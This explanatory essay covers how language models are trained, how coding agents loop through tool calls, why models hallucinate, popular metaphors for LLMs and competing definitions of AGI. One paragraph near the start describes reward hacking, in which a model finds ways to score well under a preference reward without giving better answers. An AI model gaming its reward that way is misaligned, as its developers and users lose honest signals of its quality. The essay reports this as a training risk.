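DeepSeek tested its R1 model at several points in training, so we can compare the effects of different rewards. Two of the tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, use an AI judge to compare answers to open-ended requests.

| Test | After first example answers | After reinforcement learning on reasoning | After more example answers | Finished model |
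| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points and the AlpacaEval score by about 6, while the Arena-Hard score fell. The two preference scores, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, rose sharply only in the final stage, when the researchers added a reward model for general requests. This shows that training can also make a model's answers more preferred, at least by an AI judge.

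But the researchers used the preference reward in only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because using it for longer could lead to *reward hacking*, in which the language model finds ways to score well without giving better answers. A program that checks a sum is much harder to exploit in this way. Guo and colleagues say that a dependable reward is difficult to build for some tasks, such as writing. They trained their own reward model on an older DeepSeek model's judgements, which they collected with Arena-Hard's prompt format, so part of the Arena-Hard gain may only reflect similarities between how the reward model and the benchmark judge answers.

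This is good evidence that skills can be trained more intensively when their results can be checked, but weaker evidence that such training explains why current models' abilities are so uneven. The timing of recent progress gives that explanation some support. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

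Checkable rewards probably explain part of the unevenness, but the public evidence doesn't show how much. Companies also have commercial reasons to put more effort into code than into short stories, and Pachocki links OpenAI's recent maths results to better pretraining.

### The agent loop

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix an invoice program that charges tax twice on some orders. The harness builds a prompt from the request, the developer's instructions and a list of tools, such as one for searching files and one for running tests.

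The model can't open a file itself. It writes a *tool call*, a short piece of text in an agreed format that specifies a tool and what to do with it, here a search for "tax". The harness recognises the format, runs the search, which finds three files, and adds the result to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text and writes another tool call to read one of the files.

The model finds that a discount function adds tax to a price that already includes tax. It calls the editing tool to remove the extra line, then calls the test tool. The harness returns the results, with 41 tests passing and one failing. The model has to work out whether its fix is wrong or the failing test was written to match the old mistake, so it reads the test and then changes the fix. When all the tests pass, it writes an ordinary reply with no tool call, which ends the loop. The harness can also end the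 loop when the run reaches a limit on time or money.

The agent's progress exists only in the files it has changed and in the text it can still read.

Reinforcement learning can also train a model for this kind of work. Software runs the whole loop, checks the final state and rewards success. DeepSeek's 2025 model couldn't use tools, and its developers had applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. Progress has been fast since then. In February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the view that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

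Agents can still stop at the wrong moment. Willison reports that the developer Theo Browne asked GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for the video game Outer Wilds. Two hours later, the model was waiting for him to say which of two internal video files a reviewer used, which he couldn't know.

### Why models give confident false answers

A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

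They trace such errors first to pretraining. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. They predict that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual grading discourages it. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, which is more than the model gets for admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and "I don't know" becomes the better choice.

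Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence level t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, which is 9 points when t = 0.9. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above t. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

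Training experiments support the argument about incentives. *KARL* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards raised accuracy but eliminated "I don't know" responses. Adding a fixed reward for that response led the model to stop attempting answers early in training, before it could improve, because most of its attempts were wrong and declining earned more reward on average.

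*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested different penalties for wrong answers on a small model doing school maths problems. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered. With a penalty of about 2.9 points, answering was worthwhile above 75% accuracy. The model passed that level within 40 training steps and continued to answer 94% of the problems. A penalty of about 9.4 points raised the required accuracy to 90%. In two runs with this penalty, the model reached only 77% and 80%, and within 80 training steps it had stopped answering, even though most of its answers would have been right.

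A milder reward can work better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

False answers have causes besides grading. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name could switch off the model's default refusal to answer even when it lacked the fact. Web search helps with missing facts but doesn't remove the problem. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test of 950 questions on subjects such as law and medical guidelines, each with two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.5 made false claims in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it. In some of the errors with search, the model cited a real source that didn't support the details it gave.

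Opus 4.5 is now a year old, and the newest models rarely or never invent academic references, according to an analysis described by UA.News. Models also differ greatly in how often they admit ignorance. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't get a question right. In June 2026, *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) listed rates from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Claude Fable 5 at 48%. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported 4.2% for Google's model. These figures are second-hand, and the test may have changed between the two dates. Still, such a wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce false answers.

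### Fixed weights and learning during use

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. If a user corrects its mistake about a local bus route, the correction can affect the rest of that conversation, but it doesn't change the weights used to answer the next user.

To imitate a longer memory, the product's software saves a note during or after a conversation, such as "vegetarian, lives in Leeds". When the user returns, it selects notes that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt before the model runs. An agent can do the same by writing its progress to a file and reading it later. If the software doesn't retrieve the right note, or the note is wrong, the model has no other record of what happened.

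How people use a product can still affect later models. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on prompts that customers had sent to earlier versions, and DeepSeek used prompts from users who had consented. This learning happens between versions, and the developer chooses the data.

Researchers have also tried to make a model update its own weights with new information. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite a new passage as study material, then updated its weights by training it on that material. Afterwards, the model answered more questions about the passage correctly without the passage in its prompt. But as it learned more passages this way, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

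## Which short explanations of language models are accurate

Most people who use chatbots never hear about attention or reward models, only that a chatbot is autocomplete, a parrot, or a search engine that talks. A short phrase can't cover everything, but a good one gives people accurate expectations of how models behave. A fair test of a phrase is to ask what a newcomer who believed it would expect, and check whether models behave that way.

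The psychologist Zhicheng Lin points out that several of these phrases began as analogies or arguments with a limited purpose, and became general accounts of language models only when others repeated them (Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*).

### Autocomplete, parrots and blurry copies

The description of language models as "autocomplete" comes from the word suggestions on phones and has no single author. Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* (2023) quoted an interviewee who drew the usual conclusion that AI "can't reason about the world. It is a word prediction algorithm."

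This describes the output correctly, and it also explains why a base model may answer a quiz question with more quiz questions. But it suggests that models will finish sentences well and fail at anything that takes several steps, which was a reasonable guess in early 2023 but has since proved wrong. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for instance, did well on a hard school maths competition. Language models can also use tools, unlike a phone's autocomplete. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected an early OpenAI model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test, compared with between 0.00 and 0.44 for models without tools. GeneGPT's model was still predicting tokens, but some of those tokens formed database queries.

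Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper about the dangers of ever larger language models. ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) As Lin notes, the phrase stood for a broad critique that covered the models' scale, the sources of their training text and the harm that synthetic text can do, as well as the claim that models stitch words together without reference to meaning.

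Most of what language models write recombines patterns from many sources, so "parrot" is inaccurate if it means a thing that repeats. Models do reproduce some passages, especially boilerplate and famous texts, which raises privacy and copyright problems. "Parrot" can also mean something that produces form without meaning, and the Dallas experiment counts against that description. Swapping the model's internal representation of "Texas" for "California" changed its answer to Sacramento, which suggests that something inside the model corresponds to what the words are about and affects the answer.

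Someone who thinks meaning requires contact with the world, such as having been to Texas, won't be persuaded by this or by any test of a model's answers. In that form, the parrot claim is about the definition of "meaning" and makes no predictions that a user could check. The worries about data and harm don't depend on whether it is right.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of the web" in the New Yorker in February 2023. A JPEG is an image file that saves space by throwing away detail, and the software that displays it fills the gaps with plausible detail. The comparison explains one kind of error well. It suggests that a model will get common facts right and give wrong but believable versions of rare ones. Kalai and colleagues later made a similar argument about birthdays that appear only once in the training text.

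The JPEG analogy works less well for results that weren't in the training data. Lin cites FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions by pairing a language model with a program that scored its suggestions. A similar system, AlphaEvolve, worked on 67 maths problems, matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. In both systems a program checked the model's suggestions, so the credit belongs to the combination rather than to the model alone. The analogy also leaves out the training that follows pretraining. R1-Zero, for example, improved at maths through reinforcement learning, not by storing a more accurate copy of the web.

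Some people explain bland writing by language models with a related phrase, "the average of the internet". Lin objects that this confuses everything a model could write with what it writes at the settings a company has chosen. Low temperatures, uniform instructions and training for approval all push models towards safe prose. Anyone can test this claim about products by changing the prompt.

### A search engine or database

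Few experts defend the description of a chatbot as looking up answers in a database, but it may be the most widely held. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when it answers a question. In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) reanalysed the published data and found that 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, while 28% chose the intended answer, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person writes each reply. Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing the intended answer and 44% the database.

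A database gives the same answer each time, takes each answer from a stored entry, and returns nothing when the entry is missing. DeepSeek-V3 differed in all three ways when it gave three different wrong birthdays for the same man.

The description is partly true of products that search the web. Lin reports that adding retrieved pages to GPT-4's prompt improved its accuracy on a test of current facts by 32.6% to 49.0%. The model still writes a new answer instead of returning a stored one.

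The statistician Cosma Shalizi also describes language models as "a new form of information retrieval" (Shalizi, 2025). He means that they give people access to what other people have written, not that they look up stored answers.

### A cultural technology

Shalizi developed this idea with Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and James Evans. Their 2025 article in Science, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what many buyers and producers know into one number. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

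This is the best short description of where a model's abilities come from. One of its testable predictions is that models should be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. This holds fairly well for facts, but less well for tasks such as Larni and colleagues' character tests, where random strings were sometimes easier for models than English words.

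Farrell and colleagues also suggest that large models might make culture more uniform, though they think good design could make it more varied. Lin cites evidence for both possibilities. Readers judged stories written with a model's help to be more creative, but those stories resembled one another more. In a dataset of over 4 million artworks, average novelty fell when people used AI, but the most novel work became more novel among creators who explored ideas successfully.

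They call hallucination endemic because the models "have no conception of truth and falsity", though they accept that developers can reduce it. Hallucination has certainly persisted, but their explanation is less secure, since Claude 3.5 Haiku had internal features for being unable to answer, which are at least a crude signal of what information it has and lacks. Calling hallucination endemic also doesn't help users much, because reported rates differ so widely between models.

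Their claim that "scaling" won't turn large models into intelligent agents is the hardest to judge. By intelligent agents, they mean systems that act on a changing world, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and design new goals. When Claude Fable 5.2 spent eight days building an operating system, it acted and revised its picture a good deal, but an engineer set the goal. Developers had also added reinforcement learning and better harnesses, so the run doesn't show what scale alone can do. Farrell and Shalizi restated their position in *AI as Social Technology* in May 2026, and they still call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may be right about motives, but it would now be badly wrong to conclude that a model can't carry out a long task.

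### Role play and the assistant with no memory

In a 2023 article in Nature, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. The prompt sets up a conversation with a helpful assistant, and the model continues it as such a character would. This explains why a line of instructions can change a chatbot's whole manner, and why "I'm so happy to help" is poor evidence of actual happiness.

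In a game of twenty questions, a person picks an object and keeps it in mind. If a chatbot takes this role and the user regenerates its final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A model can avoid this by writing the object down in its reasoning text, as long as that text stays in its context.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, an actor exists apart from the role, which suggests that there is a neutral model underneath the assistant. Lin argues that there isn't one, because post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. For example, DeepSeek-R1's refusals on Chinese political topics came partly from its weights and partly from filters in the official app. Independent groups retrained the published weights so that the model answered those questions and kept its reasoning ability, so the character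 can be changed, but not simply removed. Second, a model that plays a programmer writes working code, unlike an actor who plays a surgeon but can't operate.

Some advice on writing prompts describes the model as a capable assistant who arrives with no memory of you or the task. Mowshowitz, for example, quotes a tip about waking up with no memory. This description suggests that explaining the background will improve the answer, and that correcting the model today won't help whoever uses it tomorrow. Both are usually true, so this is the most useful of these descriptions for everyday work.

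Saying that a model "remembers nothing" can mislead people about privacy, because the company may keep logs and saved notes long after the conversation ends. Lin considers this as much a mistake as saying "it remembers me", and suggests asking where a product stores information. Calling a model "capable" can also mislead. A human assistant who could solve competition maths problems could also count a hundred items, but many of the models in Dai and Fan's test couldn't.

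### The dispute over "just predicts the next word"

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, agrees that language models are trained to predict the next word but thinks this task is special. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), he argues that predicting text well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He says that once a model has mastered language, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things.

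In the text "Seven friends split a bill of £84 equally, so each paid £", the next token should be "12". A model could have memorised that sentence, but it can't memorise every possible bill, so training favours weights that do something like division.

In a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig claimed that frontier models were competent at almost any information task that people can do, as long as it can be put into language and its result can be measured. They relied mainly on models' ability to learn from the prompt. A user can describe a task that the designers never thought of, and the model will attempt it. One of their examples asks for "equiantonyms", opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate". But a model can attempt a task without being good at it, and this one depends on counting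 letters, which is awkward for models because they process text as tokens.

Agüera y Arcas adds that people who lose language through brain damage can still do maths or play chess, whereas language and reasoning are not cleanly separate in a model. Anthropic's 2026 work on the Jacobian lens complicates the claim about models, because suppressing some internal activity harmed Claude's complex reasoning but not its fluency.

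Critics answer that training on text produces a statistical approximation of knowledge. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) describes a model as numerical rules that shift words to their most plausible neighbours. He argues that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, and that saying it does know the law is a further inference. He also considers the evidence for thought circular, because the outward signs of thought can't prove that a system thinks when engineers built it to produce those signs.

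The circularity objection is strong when the only test of an answer is a reader's impression, but much weaker when something else checks the result. Salvaggio accepts this for code, which either runs or doesn't, and Lean was used to check the Riemann proof.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish criticisms that test results can answer from those they can't. If a critic says that a method won't work, a well-made test can show otherwise when a system using that method passes it. No result can satisfy a critic who says that only a system built in a certain way can count as intelligent, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject that demand. But they also warn that while we can assume a person who passes a law exam has a range of related skills, we can't assume the same of a model.

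Much of the argument comes from treating a training goal as a limit on ability. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors reproduce, yet humans can also do number theory. Pretraining favours any weights that lower the loss, whether they carry out a general method or a shortcut that happens to work on common cases. So "it was trained to predict text" doesn't settle whether a model can reason. It's fair to call the result an approximation, but what matters is how good it is on the task at hand, including unusual versions of it. "Trained to predict text" is also out of date as a description of training, because reinforcement learning rewards whole answers for being right or for pleasing people.

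### What people believe, and whether explaining helps

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked about 1,000 American adults a month to complete the sentence "AI is like...". They collected 11,790 valid answers over 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common comparisons were with a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%) and an assistant (8%). Only 0.5% of people compared AI to a thief. Over the period, comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and comparisons with computers and search engines became less common.

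People who chose warmer metaphors for AI tended to trust it more. Demographics, survey month and how much people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their tone raised that to 21%. The survey can't show whether people's metaphors affect their trust or the other way around.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024, they assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, one presented them as tools, and one presented them as companions. Participants then rated how far such models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating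 was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. Participants trusted the models' output more after the tool video (4.77) than after the companion video (4.31).

The second experiment, in August 2025, tested whether the videos changed what people do. The 604 participants answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen. When Theta contradicted itself, the machine video reduced agreement to 57%, compared with 62% across all the groups. When Theta was consistent, people who had seen that video agreed 87% of the time, although half of the consistent answers were wrong.

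So a short explanation of the mechanism made people slightly better at noticing visible faults but didn't help them resist fluent false answers. This is unsurprising, since Theta gave no sources and the questions were outside most people's knowledge. Mishra worries that belief in the database leads people to trust false answers. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that correcting the belief may not reduce that trust much.

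Using chatbots doesn't seem to teach people that these systems can make things up either. In the 2025 survey, 49% of users and 52% of non-users knew this, a gap too small to mean much. Teaching has had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a lesson on AI improved how students managed their use of a model in a science task, but a 2025 preprint it cites reports that a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

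### An explanation to pass on

A useful explanation therefore has to tell people what to do as well as how the system works. This one is short enough to repeat:

> ChatGPT and similar products run on a language model, a program that writes one small piece of text at a time by calculating what is likely to come next, given everything written so far. It learned to do this from an enormous amount of text, and predicting that text well required learning a great deal about the world. Companies then trained it further, using answers people preferred and problems whose solutions a computer could check. It builds answers from patterns it learned rather than looking them up in a database, so it can solve a hard problem and then invent a book that doesn't exist, in the same confident tone. Some products let it search the web or run programs, which helps, but it can still misread what it finds. It doesn't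 learn from your conversation the way a colleague would. Beyond its training, it can use only what is in the conversation and any notes the product has saved, so it helps to give it the information it needs. It's also worth checking anything important against another source. Even if it does one job brilliantly, it may fail at the next.

The explanation leaves out reasoning text, which accounts for much of the models' recent progress in maths. It also leaves out the random draw, so it doesn't explain why two people who ask the same question can get different replies. "Likely to come next" fits a base model best, because after further training a token's score depends on what earned rewards as well as on what is common in text. "Picking up a great deal about the world" ignores the dispute about whether a model knows anything or only behaves as if it does.

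## What a claim of human-level performance has to specify

Suppose several hundred people and one AI system translate the same German tenancy agreement into English, and markers who don't know who wrote what score each translation out of 100. The average adult scores 20, the median professional translator 75 and the best professional 95. The system scores 80. (All these numbers are invented.)

One newspaper reports that the system translates far better than people do, another that it slightly beats a typical professional, and a third that it still falls short of human translators. All three are correct, because they rely on the same scores but compare the system with different groups of people. More testing wouldn't resolve the differences between their reports.

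The right comparison group depends on the decision. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd argues that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, because employers hire people who specialise in a job. Comparing AI with specialists makes sense for a translation agency. But a tenant who can't afford a translator would otherwise rely on the little German she remembers from school, so the average adult is the realistic comparison for her.

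A claim of human-level performance also has to specify the task precisely. A good score for translating one tenancy agreement is weak evidence that a system can translate poems or subtitles, or translate into Welsh. "Translation" can also count as one task or as hundreds, one for each pair of languages and type of text. This matters because several definitions of AGI require success on "most" tasks, and whoever writes the list can change the result by splitting an area where the system does well into many entries.

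### Time, tools, cost and attempts

If the professionals had an hour each, giving them an afternoon instead might raise their median from 75 to 85, above the same system's score. Tools have a similar effect. One commenter on Todd's essay is sceptical of all definitions based on human ability because an expert is far better at maths with pencil and paper than without, and better still with mathematical software.

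A fair test could give people and AI systems the same tools, instructions and answer format, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). But they would also test an AI system with whatever tools its developer has built in, because outsiders often can't separate the system's parts and customers use the whole system. They acknowledge that a better harness would then make a model seem more intelligent, just as a calculator could make a person seem more intelligent.

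Cost matters because a system may be able to do a task, but only at a price nobody would pay. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reported in early 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 per puzzle on the ARC-AGI reasoning test when run efficiently, and about $3,000 in a more expensive setting.

The number of attempts can change a result even more. If a system solves a problem 60% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The 99% figure matters when something can pick out the right answer, as Lean could for the Riemann proof. The 8% figure is closer to what matters when an agent books five trips and nobody checks them.

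An average score can also hide unreliable work. The translation system would average 80 if it scored 88 on nine agreements in ten and 8 on the tenth. It might score 8 because it dropped the word "not" from the clause about ending the lease. A professional who always scores between 70 and 80 has a lower average, but a law firm might sensibly prefer her. A claim of human-level performance therefore has to specify a required success rate as well as a typical score.

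### Passing for a person

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test that doesn't score abilities separately. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that they are the human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably identify the person.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this three-way version with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for finding study participants. The judge talked to both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was human. Software delayed the machine's messages to imitate the time a person takes to read and type.

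Some versions of the models received a basic prompt to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, writes very short replies with some slang and doesn't claim to know much. The table shows how often judges chose each system over the real person as the human, across 1,023 games in total. Guessing would produce a rate of 50%.

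| System | With the persona | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot | not applicable | 23% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat its human competitors 69% of the time among the students and 76% among the Prolific participants. With the same weights but no persona, it won half as often. Someone could argue that the prompt's writer deserves the credit, but Jones and Bergen reply that further training could build the same behaviour into the model, and that adapting so easily is part of what makes these models capable.

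Jones and Bergen accept that their test measures humanlikeness, and intelligence only indirectly. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When judges picked a witness as human because the witness didn't know something, they were usually right, so a model has to hide much of what it knows. A test of ability shouldn't penalise a system for knowing too much.

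*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) objects that the Turing test often shows how easy people are to fool. Judges chose ELIZA as the human 23% of the time, which gives this some support, although several did so because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Jones and Bergen answer that a model has to seem more human than a real person in the same game, which simple tricks alone can't achieve. This answers the worry about gullible judges well, but five minutes of chat still isn't a broad test. The 73% result is strong evidence that an early-2025 model could replace a stranger in a short text conversation, but only weak evidence that it could do that person's job.

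### Definitions based on work and skill

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition specifies what kind of task counts and excludes systems that need constant help. It doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform, whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether the work includes physical tasks such as fixing a boiler. Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021, which suggests that it didn't have physical work in mind.

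Morris and colleagues have two further objections. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. And if the definition depends on value a system has produced, a law that keeps AI out of courtrooms could stop a system from qualifying even if it argued cases very well. They would judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

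OpenAI has moved away from treating AGI as a single threshold. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he no longer saw AGI as "a moment in time", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's 2026 principles put less weight on AGI than its 2018 charter did.

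Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with levels:

| Level | Performance on a task |
| --- | --- |
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | better than everyone |

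The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. In the invented example, the system is Competent at translating tenancy agreements because it beats the median translator. The average adult's score of 20 doesn't affect this rating. An Expert rating would depend on the scores of the top tenth of translators, which the example doesn't include.

A chess program can be Superhuman at its one task. To be rated at a level as a general system, an AI has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI" because they were Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most tasks. Todd reports that the paper's 2025 update left this rating unchanged, but the update predates all the models of 2026. The rating was approximate because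 no standard set of tasks existed for measuring the levels.

The framework divides performance into levels but treats generality as all or nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Requiring a level of performance on only "most" tasks is also lenient, because a system could fall below the median professional on two-fifths of the tasks and still count as a Competent AGI.

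Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who worked on the levels, has described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He calls this kind of threshold "minimal AGI". The word "typically" affects both which tasks count and how well a system must do them. Translating a German contract doesn't count, because most people can't do it. The tasks that count are those nearly everyone can do, such as following the plot of a film or remembering what a colleague asked for last week. A system could pass every professional exam and still miss this threshold because it fails at something a teenager finds easy. Todd reports a similar definition from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, which requires AI to match or beat people at almost every mental task they do.

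### Scoring ten abilities

Psychologists have spent more than a century working out how human abilities relate to one another. One result is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups abilities by whether people who do well on one test also tend to do well on another. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use it to give a number to their own definition, an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10 points:

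| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 answered in its "Auto" mode, which adjusts the amount of reasoning automatically. It earned 57 points on a checklist, which doesn't mean that it outperformed 57% of adults or has 57% of a person's intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100 represents somebody who has mastered everything they test, so it isn't the score of a typical graduate.

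The checklist also doesn't measure ability beyond that level. GPT-5 earned all 10 points in maths, which cover arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, and a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score the same. This cap makes sense for checking whether a system lacks anything a well-educated adult has, but it makes the total a poor summary of what the system can do.

The zero for storing memories also depends on whether notes and long context windows count as memory. The test asks, for example, whether a system can recall an address or a shopping list from earlier, and products often manage this by saving notes or using a very long context window. Hendrycks and colleagues treat long contexts as a workaround that hides a missing ability, because they are expensive and don't scale to weeks of experience. Burnell and colleagues, who test the whole system with its built-in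 tools, would probably give a product more credit for its notes. Most employers accept that people use diaries, but a person whose only memory was a diary would struggle at many jobs.

Newer models could well score higher. Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 with an agent harness would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100% on every ability. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the well-known 57% is the score of GPT-5, which is more than a year older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

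People grade systems on the checklist by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different totals. In their March 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues criticized earlier efforts for lacking solid comparisons with human performance. They proposed giving a large sample of adults the same tasks as the system and reporting the share of people it outscores. If it outscored 640 of 1,000 adults on reasoning, it would be at the 64th percentile for reasoning.

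Their ten abilities, which they call *faculties*, are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Generation means producing speech, text or actions. Metacognition means knowing and controlling one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and holding back a first impulse. Neither knowledge nor maths has its own category. Speed made up a tenth of the earlier checklist, but here it is measured separately because it depends partly on hardware.

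The sample would represent all adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, roughly high school. This is a reasonable comparison group for attention or planning, but it would set a very low bar for specialist work. For example, anyone who knows German would be near the top of the sample at translating it. Burnell and colleagues say that a company still has to test a system on the specific work it will do.

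They also ask for private test questions and an outside audit, which would make this the most carefully specified of the definitions based on human performance. But their paper doesn't score any real systems, and its three example profiles are hypothetical. It also says existing tests leave large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

### How quickly a system learns

All the definitions so far are based on what a system can do at the time of the test. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created ARC-AGI, instead defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million, they would score the same on a test of skill, but the first shows far more intelligence by Chollet's definition.

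Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Since every puzzle has its own rule, practice on one shouldn't help much with the next.

Critics doubt that success on these puzzles shows general ability. The computer scientist Ben Recht, quoted in Science News, calls the test "so specific and weird". José Hernández-Orallo, another computer scientist, suggests that it may partly measure how well a model recognises images, because earlier models solved similar problems when researchers described the grids in words. With enough computing power, some models can also generate many possible answers and choose the best fit, which is the opposite of learning efficiently.

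Scores have changed fast. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was beating the human baseline in nearly all the levels of the newer ARC-AGI-3, according to the foundation that runs it. ARC-AGI-3 is the closest measure to Chollet's idea because it measures how efficiently a player acts in an unfamiliar game. But it doesn't account for earlier practice, and someone could fairly object that Astra had read more text than any human player could in a thousand lifetimes.

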